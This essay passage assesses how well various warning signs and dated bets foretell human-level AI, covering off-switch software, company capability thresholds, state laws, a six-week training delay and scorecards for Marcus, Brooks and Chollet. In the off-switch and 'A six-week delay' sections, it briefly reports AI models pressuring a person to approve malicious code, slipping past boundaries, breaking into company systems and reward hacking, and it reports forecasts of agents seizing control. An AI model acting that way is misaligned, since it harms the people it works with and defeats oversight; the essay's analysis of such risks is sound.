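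*Response to Oren Etzioni* objected that a sign cannot both show that human-level AI is near and leave ample time before it arrives. Etzioni's Stanford interview suggests an answer. Someone who believed human-level AI was fifty or a hundred years away, and then learned it was fifteen years away, would find it much closer than expected but still have fifteen years to prepare. On this reading the premise is coherent, but it depends on AI progressing slowly after the sign appears.

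Etzioni told Stanford HAI that fully self-driving cars were further away than people thought and would arrive gradually, so society would have time to get used to them. He has been right so far. But language models, which were the first to trigger one of his canaries, developed much faster than he expected.

Several forecasters now think little time remains. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to a METR report on the acceleration of AI research in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The next day, Croxton (2026) reported in *I was seriously wrong* that experts considered superintelligence possible as soon as 2027.

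If superintelligence arrives between 2027 and 2030, the lead time from GPT-4 will be at most about eight years and possibly less than four. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics, and experts have often been wrong about such dates. But human-level AI would have to arrive well after 2030 for the premise of ample time to prepare to hold comfortably.

Preparation also involves more than engineering. The time available is ample only if

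$$T \ge a + d + w,$$

where $T$ is the lead time, $a$ is how long people take to agree that a sign has appeared, $d$ is how long they take to decide what to do, and $w$ is how long the work takes. Etzioni's article considers only $T$ and $w$. If $T$ is six years, and agreeing and deciding take two years each, a three-year project to build an off-switch will finish a year too late.

### Off-switches

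In his August 2026 column, Etzioni wrote that the impregnable off-switch he had called for in 2017 was now "a product category". His main example is Certiv, a Seattle startup that launched in March with $4.2 million. Its software runs on an employee's computer, checks whether each action an agent attempts follows company policy, and blocks violations. Another company, CodeIntegrity, is building something similar.

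These products can stop an office agent from deleting files or sending data to a stranger. They are useful and did not exist when Etzioni wrote his canary article, but they are far from an impregnable off-switch. He also mentions Armadin, which raised $190 million, about 45 times what Certiv raised, to apply autonomous agents to offensive security. Three startups are too few to measure a market, but these sums are little evidence that off-switches have become a major engineering effort.

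Etzioni answers two common objections. The first is that AI will persuade people not to use the switch. He cites a case where a model tried to pressure someone into approving malicious code and the person refused. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, considered it a close call because only human vigilance had prevented the approval. He concludes that people need better technical barriers. The second objection is that AI will act too fast for people to react. He replies that stock exchanges solve the same problem with circuit breakers that trip automatically.

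Both replies are sensible for present systems. The comparison with circuit breakers is weaker for more capable systems, which could look for ways around the rules, as a falling market cannot. Etzioni argues that the extreme forms of both objections assume that AI is omnipotent, but to get past a boundary, a system only has to find a gap before the people who maintain the boundary do. Systems well short of superintelligence did that in the summer of 2026.

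Strict boundaries can also prevent evaluators from measuring what agents are able to do, which is why the AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access. It now says that evaluators must justify such access.

### Red lines

Developers have set red lines for themselves, called capability thresholds. Each threshold is a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or automating AI research, and the company states which safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Unlike Etzioni's canaries, these thresholds come with a response that the developer has committed to in advance.

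Company thresholds are weak safeguards because the company writes the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it, and it stands to lose money if the answer is yes. Outside review helps only a little, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed. Etzioni now holds that corporate self-regulation will not work, so thresholds alone are not the preparation he had in mind.

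Laws have started to make such policies compulsory. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the two most important. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

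Both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and the companies still choose their own thresholds. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but these do not start until 2028.

| Measure | In effect from | Time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first thresholds | September 2023 | 6 months |
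| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 2 years, 10 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 3 years, 10 months |
| Independent audits in Illinois | 2028 | at least 4 years, 9 months |

By legislative standards this is not especially slow. But if superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will come before the first compulsory audit.

A deadline for reporting incidents also has limits. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes that on September 18 Google announced that its models had broken into three companies' systems in May. A law can shorten the time between when a company discovers an incident and when it reports it, but does less about incidents the company has not noticed.

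### A six-week delay

According to Democracy Now!, senior employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 calling for international efforts to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight, which suggests they doubted that there was ample time to prepare.

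In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that AI agents acting together could gain control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, if companies did not give safeguards more time (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed his call, but Millar found Altman's and Amodei's statements full of contradictions.

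On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had acted alone and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

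In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay. At that rate, gaining a month would take more than a year of delay. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors have not stopped. A pause by all the leading companies could gain far more time per week, so the estimate mostly shows how little one company can do alone.

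The estimate of two or three days also understates the value of the delay, because the company's safety staff get at least six weeks to work on a model before its training starts. Whether that helps depends on what they can finish in six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that may be wrong, but the delay would amount to ample time only if the true figure were many times higher.

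### In time, or late

Someone defending Etzioni could argue that people got a warning and are acting on it. The fourth canary was triggered in 2023, the first thresholds appeared that year, and laws and a training delay followed while human-level AI had still not arrived. The incidents of 2026 were serious, but they led to new boundaries and more disclosure and did not end in disaster. Much of the useful engineering, such as software that limits an agent's access, would also have been hard to design in 2015, before anyone knew what agents would look like.

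But the canaries did not cause most of the action. Nobody passed a law because a machine could discuss a rich topic or because Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Developers based their thresholds on weapons, hacking and automated research. Millar's list of events that preceded the autumn's calls for a slowdown consists of security failures, misuse and a researcher's resignation. The main exception is automated research, which is close to Etzioni's first canary. METR's report on it led forecasters to shorten their estimates, even though that canary is only partly met.

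The measures also fall short of what he expected. He wanted robust off-switches, but three years and nine months after GPT-4, the products he cites limit what office software can do. He also wanted people to identify lines that AI must not cross, but companies draw most of those lines and can change them. Some researchers doubt that evidence will arrive early enough. In the October essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) estimates the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though others put the risk far lower. But if the decisive facts about such systems become visible only once the systems exist, no canary can leave time to prepare for them.

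The second reading is better supported. In 2020 Etzioni argued that concern about superintelligence could wait because there would be ample time to prepare. That argument needed good reason to believe in advance that the time would be ample, and he offered none. Preparation has also gone more slowly than his premise required. Human-level AI could still be decades away, in which case the time will have been ample.

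Some of the preparation exists only because people did not wait. When Etzioni explained the break-ins of 2026, he used the term "reward hacking" for systems that find an unintended way to a high score. He credited the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and five co-authors published in 2016, four years before Etzioni named his canaries.

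## Dated tests and bets by Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks

Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks set dates for their tests. Etzioni did not, so nobody can say whether one of his canaries was triggered early. Marcus also offered to bet money, and Brooks promised to score his own predictions every January until 2050. Neither man called his tests canaries, but if a machine does something years before a well-informed skeptic thought it could, AI is probably advancing faster than he believed.

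### Five tests for Elon Musk

In 2014, after claims that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Marcus proposed a harder test in *The New Yorker*. His "comprehension challenge" would require a machine to watch a film and explain who the characters were, what they wanted and why they were in conflict.

He made the challenge part of a bet in 2022, after Elon Musk said that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to do any of the following:

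1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert. Gluing together existing libraries doesn't count.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

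Marcus adapted the list from one he had written with Ernest Davis, who had also worked on the Winograd schemas. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks, since one or two would not show that it was general. Marcus staked $100,000. Several people matched his stake within a week, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer at $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk had not replied by then. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three tests, which was a fair clarification because generality was already the stated point in the original letter.

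In the letter, Marcus also explains why he expected AI to fail his tests. Deep learning does well where it has plenty of examples and badly in rare situations, and he considered it much better at recognizing objects than at planning or reading. He thought human-level AI would need techniques not yet invented, and that seven years might be too short to invent and apply them. If systems built mainly on deep learning passed his tests, that would be evidence that he was wrong about the limits of deep learning as well as the timing.

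In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. In a later post, he noted that to win, he and his partner in the offer would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. He thought there were probably hundreds, perhaps millions. He would have won, since even in August 2026 a leading model was still worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals. But a bet on these terms is a poor test of human-level AI, because the skeptic would still win if a system matched ordinary people at nearly everything but fell short of the best person at one task.

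### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus finally had an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. Their announcement of the bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

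With a probability $p$ that AI manages eight tasks, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if

$$2{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. Marcus warned readers not to take the odds as a sign of doubt on his side.

A panel acceptable to both men will judge whether AI could feasibly do each task with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI doesn't fail a task merely because no company saw a reason to try it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men left out cooking and other physical work so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

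| Task | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Partly met | Models can discuss video, but may not do so reliably over a whole film |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably met | Models can take in a whole novel and discuss motives |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Probably met | The text is short, and software can check it against sources |
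| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly met | Leading models do well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar but simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met | Software can look up every case that a draft cites |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Partly met | AI can prove that code lacks certain kinds of bug |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books almost unaided | Not met | No AI-written book has a comparable reputation |
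| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays almost unaided | Not met | The same is true of screenplays |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | Partly met | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance |
| Convert arbitrary published proofs into checkable form | Partly met | AI writes enormous formal proofs, but nobody has run the agreed test |

The three "probably met" verdicts are the least certain, because they are based on models' general abilities rather than a trial of the task as worded. The verdict on legal briefs also depends on the tailoring that the bet allows. Without it, a model can invent a precedent, as Brooks complained in January 2026, but a developer can add a step that rejects any case missing from a legal database.

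If these verdicts are right, Brundage needs all eight tasks in the table other than the books and the screenplays, though either of those could replace one of the eight. He cannot win without at least one of the books, screenplays or scientific discoveries, because the other tasks add up to only seven. A commenter under the announcement pointed out that those three go well beyond human-level AI and verge on superintelligence. Most people could not write a Pulitzer-caliber book, so Marcus could win the bet even if human-level AI already existed.

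The two men nevertheless agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so the test is more informative if AI passes it than if it fails. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus prediction page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. They also gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030, which would satisfy the condition he had offered Musk, at least if separate systems counted.

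### Published proofs and the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the zeta function to the other complex numbers except $s=1$. The extended function equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians cared whether he was right because the location of the zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

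The proof came as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines. A proof in Lean works as follows:

1. Somebody writes the theorem as a formal statement. Its terms, such as "complex number", need exact definitions, which usually come from a shared library called Mathlib.
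2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as a series of steps. Each step applies a rule of logic or a theorem that somebody has already proved in Lean.
3. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step, and rejects the proof if even one fails.

Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, illustrates the library's purpose with a deliberately silly example. If the library contains a proof that all dogs are blue, anyone who meets a new dog can use that proof to determine its color without looking. Since the computer checks the steps, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. That leaves them a page to check, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organizations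 behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in the result a day after its release.

This was a far greater achievement than Marcus's proof task requires, but the task is different. It starts with a proof that a mathematician has written for other mathematicians. Such proofs skip steps, use notation loosely and sometimes call a step obvious when it isn't, so a system has to work out what the author meant and supply what is missing. Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language, so his proof doesn't show that Claude can do this with other people's work.

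A smaller result from August comes closer. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a different result about the zeta function and wrote that up as a paper. Claude and Eric Easley, an Anthropic employee, also produced a Lean version. Formalizing one result of its own, with help, is still a long way from formalizing arbitrary proofs.

Marcus and Brundage also made the task more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges are to choose 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only proofs that build on definitions and theorems already in formal libraries, or within a limited amount of extra reading. AI must convert all 20. If a system succeeds with each proof with probability $p$, independently of the others, it passes with probability

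$$p^{20}.$$

A system that converts 95 percent of proofs would pass 36 percent of the time, and it would need to convert about 96.6 percent to have an even chance. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean can probably formalize most arguments that people already understand, but that one success is weak evidence that it would never fail, as the rule requires.

Marcus could also claim that his diagnosis was partly right. In 2022 he wanted deep learning to become one tool among many, and Lean is a different kind of tool that follows explicit rules and learns nothing from examples. But Claude, a deep learning system, supplied the ideas and the code, which is work Marcus had thought deep learning could not do.

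### What 123 verified libraries prove about code

Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning did not yet have the tools for writing verifiable code, and that Musk would probably need them to win. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a project with the company Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

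Such a proof is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input within its scope, while a tester tries only a few thousand. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. People have verified software this way for decades, but the work was laborious. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

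For the code task, the project shows that AI can rule out specified kinds of bug in many real software libraries, but not that it can write bug-free programs to order. Other people had written most of the code, and the proofs covered only certain properties. A library can be free of memory errors and still add up an invoice wrongly. Marcus also asked for a program written from a description in ordinary language, and no proof can supply what the description leaves out. If a shop owner asks for software that "handles returns" and never mentions gifts, nobody can prove that the program treats gifts correctly, because the owner hasn't said what correct would be.

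The Riemann proof satisfies much of Marcus's code task. It is code, it is more than a thousand times as long as he required, and it meets its specification exactly. But that specification is a formal statement, and nobody runs a proof to get work done. The task is partly met, and the hardest remaining part is finding out what a non-expert wants.

### Marcus on the results of 2025 and 2026

In a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, Marcus argued that pure scaling, or making models larger and training them on more data, had failed to produce human-level AI. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to place points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long thought that arrangements resembling square grids were best, but an OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the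 math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* and urged people to read the fine print.

Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but argued that many people had misunderstood it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have found the proof alone. He denied that human-level AI had arrived, because if it had, "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician". He also doubted that the proof was very useful, because it was 250,000 pages long and nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it.

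His point about guidance matters for the bet because the discovery task allows "little or no human involvement". As an argument about human-level AI, it is weaker than he suggests. Hardly any mathematician alive could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, so needing an expert's help with it does not put a system below the human level. His conclusion is right for a simpler reason, which is that one proof, however difficult, is not evidence about intellectual work outside mathematics. Singal also notes that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit than he gave himself.

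The complaint about length became much weaker within days. Alpöge admitted that he had padded the proof because he found big numbers funny, and Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages. On November 25 a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Marcus's doubt about general lessons still stands, because nobody has yet explained either version in a way that most mathematicians could follow.

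Yudkowsky saw the same event as a canary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that over three decades people had named this theorem in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky worries that the same methods would make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

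Progress on the ten tasks gives this some support. Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid, and a memory-safety proof either passes or fails. No program can check whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, and AI has made the least visible progress on the books and screenplays. Agents that do research on AI show the same pattern.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published three tables of predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He used three kinds of date. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050, when he will be 95. He thought the field was less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, though he admitted he had made the figure up. He expected separate solutions to separate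 problems, rather than a general system, "for a long, long time to come".

Brooks based his predictions on how much of a technology already existed. If nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, he considered it very far off, and if it existed only as a prototype, still far off. If companies already used most of it at scale, he thought it might come fairly soon. For driverless cars, he said his milestones concerned sustainable businesses, not demonstrations.

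A NET date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so Brooks still scores a success if the event happens much later or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 9 percent, so he counts the prediction as correct but calls it wildly optimistic. A good record on NET dates shows that he was rarely too pessimistic, but not that he knew when events would happen. His predictions with a BY date were riskier.

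Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth of his yearly reviews, that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He updated several of them in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he also retired the long tables. These are the entries closest to human-level AI, together with the two main ones on taxis.

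| Entry | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's scoring in 2026 | Verdict on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Looks early, but people help the cars | Partly met |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Not met |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026 | No demonstration yet | Not met |
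| A conversational agent with long-term context and no repeated patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic | Partly met |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | Not met |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open | Not met |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | NIML | Open | Not met |

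### The dispute over Waymo

The taxi entry dated 2032 is the one most readers argue about. Brooks grants that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. In 2025 he created a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but differ from what companies had promised. In July he explained that he wants to claim accuracy in these cases.

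Brooks's main reason is that people help the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm it was safe to go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers to do tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. Waymo told Hiltzik, a columnist for the *Los Angeles Times*, that its staff only choose between paths the car suggests.

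Readers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about this. In calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and cited a figure of about 10,000 miles per return to manual control for Waymo. Another replied that requests for remote advice don't count as returns to manual control, and that the companies keep the number of requests secret. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a reader had complained that the standard was so vague that nothing Waymo did could meet it.

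The original wording supports the critics on remote help, because the 2018 entry requires a driverless taxi service and doesn't exclude remote advice. In the same post, Brooks wrote that truly unoccupied cars had just appeared on public roads in Phoenix. He repeated a joke that they were the first "driverless driverless cars", so it was the empty driver's seat that impressed him at the time.

But Brooks has a better defense in the entry's wording, which requires arbitrary pickup and drop-off points like Uber's. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his house. The entry was therefore only partly met, years before 2032, which makes his prediction neither a success nor a clear failure.

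His treatment of the 50-city entry is fairer to his critics but less consistent with this. In July he relaxed the definition to include services with remote staff, which made his prediction easier to disprove, but he still expected to be right. Waymo had been in five cities at the end of 2025, and he expected it to reach ten in 2026. It was in 15 metropolitan areas by November. Tripling again would bring it to 45 by the end of 2027, so the prediction will probably hold, but by a much smaller margin than he thought. Since he now counts services with remote staff here, he should also count them under the 2032 entry.

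One of Brooks's older predictions may simply have been wrong. He predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2022. His later tables give 2021, although he writes that he has not changed the predictions. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2024, Brooks scored the prediction as correct because Cruise had admitted that people intervened in its cars, and he assumed the same of Waymo.

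### Houses, mice, dogs and children

Brooks says that no robot has shown it can cope with a cluttered home and even a single step. He excludes small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful after crossing a room. The same critic on Hacker News correctly objected that neither condition appears in the 2018 prediction, and that a laboratory demonstration doesn't have to be safe for children. Another reader made a better case for excluding these robots, because they charge through clutter and the prediction requires navigating around it. Nobody in the thread named a robot that could get around almost any American home, so the prediction is not met even without the added conditions.

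This also bears on the cook in Marcus's five tests, because a robot has to reach the kitchen reliably before it can work there as a competent cook. In July, Brooks described the homes in companies' videos of humanoid robots as movie sets, with wide walkways and no people. He has some authority on this, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

The entries about animals and children are closer to general understanding, but much harder to score. Brooks wrote in 2018 that he would need a separate post to explain what he meant by an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse. He said only that, for AI systems of the time, every day repeated the one before. A reader named Tony objected that the robot in the entry about dogs only has to *seem* as attentive as a dog, which lets engineers use shortcuts. He expected people to have pet-like experiences with robots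 within five years. In reply, Brooks discussed how skillfully dogs use their paws and mouths, but did not say how to measure faithfulness.

The entry about a six-year-old is worse in this respect because it requires a robot to have a "real idea" of its own existence, which a skeptic could deny of any machine, whatever it did. If no behavior could satisfy the entry, the fact that it is still open is not evidence that human-level AI is far away.

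### Conceding, disputing and reinterpreting

Brooks disputes the scoring when something seems to have come earlier than he predicted, as with Waymo, but he readily concedes mistakes when progress has been slower. For example, he expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT credit for half of this because it no longer fell into recognizable patterns, but he said it had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

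Brooks had predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, but admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date. According to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*, he said in January 2023 that language models might "find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems. Etzioni, by contrast, said at the end of 2023 that the arrival of general tools was his biggest surprise.

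Brooks gives his general reason in an August 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He writes that research ideas take ten to twenty years to mature, while hype can grow within months. Large-scale use takes decades, even for software, and reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years. He thinks people see progress at one of these speeds and expect it at another. When a commenter suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he answered that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different".

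History supports Brooks on cars, robots and the economy, where factories, laws and habits have to change. It supports him much less on the danger that canaries are supposed to warn of, because a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. Most of his predictions depend on products and adoption, so AI could reach human level in a laboratory while nearly all of them remained unfulfilled.

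Marcus quickly concedes results but disputes what they imply. He could do this with the Riemann hypothesis because he had never named it as a test. He has largely given up that option for the ten tasks, because he agreed in writing that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. He also let other people do the scoring, whereas Brooks scores his own predictions. Several readers on Hacker News considered this self-scoring the main weakness of Brooks's scorecard. If AI completes eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus can still argue that human-level AI needs a body or greater reliability, but he will have to explain why he did not say so when he signed the bet.

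## François Chollet's puzzles, rebuilt after each success

Unlike Marcus and Brooks, who wrote their tests once, the AI researcher François Chollet keeps making new ones. Since 2019 Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras, has helped to produce three sets of puzzles that people could solve but the best AI systems of the day could not. By December 2026 AI systems had done well on all three, and a fourth set was on the way.

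### Learning instead of skill

In an essay of November 2017, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet rejected the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would soon become vastly more intelligent than people. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence depends on its situation and that at present "our environment, not our brain" limits what people can do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he argued that improving one part of a system does not make the whole system's abilities explode. Yudkowsky replied to the essay nine days after it appeared, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument is weakest for AI research itself, where much of the environment is software that agents can already use, although experiments still require time and chips.

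Two years later, Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to the way researchers compared machines with people. They usually measured skill at a particular task, such as a board game. But with enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the result reveals little about how the system would handle anything else. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out most of the paper's formal apparatus, the intelligence of a system that reaches a given level of skill on a set of tasks $S$ is roughly

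$$I \propto \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\frac{G_t}{P_t+E_t},$$

where $G_t$ is how much task $t$ differs from what the system already knows, $P_t$ is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and $E_t$ is the experience it needs. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

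### A small puzzle

The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 rows and columns, but a tiny invented puzzle works in the same way. Each number stands for a color, and 0 is the background:

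$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&2\\0&0&2\\5&0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&5&5\\0&0&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&4\\7&0&0\\7&7&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\4&0&0\\4&4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5&5\\0&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\ ?$$

Most people soon see that the large shape takes the color of the single cell, which then disappears. The answer is a row of 2s across the top. A program that had memorized the color changes in the first example would turn every 2 into a 5 and erase the original 5s, leaving a lone 5 at the bottom. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that, in Chollet's terms, the examples are the experience and the rule is the skill. Solving the puzzles takes almost no knowledge beyond what small children have, such as the idea that a shape is one object.

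Memorization can still help, because a program that had practiced on thousands of recoloring puzzles might recognize this one as another of the same kind. Chollet acknowledged this weakness in June 2024, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorization, and that his test might not prevent it from succeeding that way.

### What o3 cost

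The puzzles stayed hard for four years. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent, with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a score of 80 percent within a year would mean that language models were on track to human-level AI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that it would happen, and said that if it did, one would have to look at how the models had done it.

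Six months later, on December 20, 2024, Chollet announced the results of a preview version of OpenAI's o3 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The foundation, which he had started that year with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, tested o3 on 100 private puzzles at two levels of computing power.

| | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
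| Less computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| More computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The extra computing solved about 12 more puzzles, at nearly $40,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The computing costs are estimates based on later prices for a similar model.

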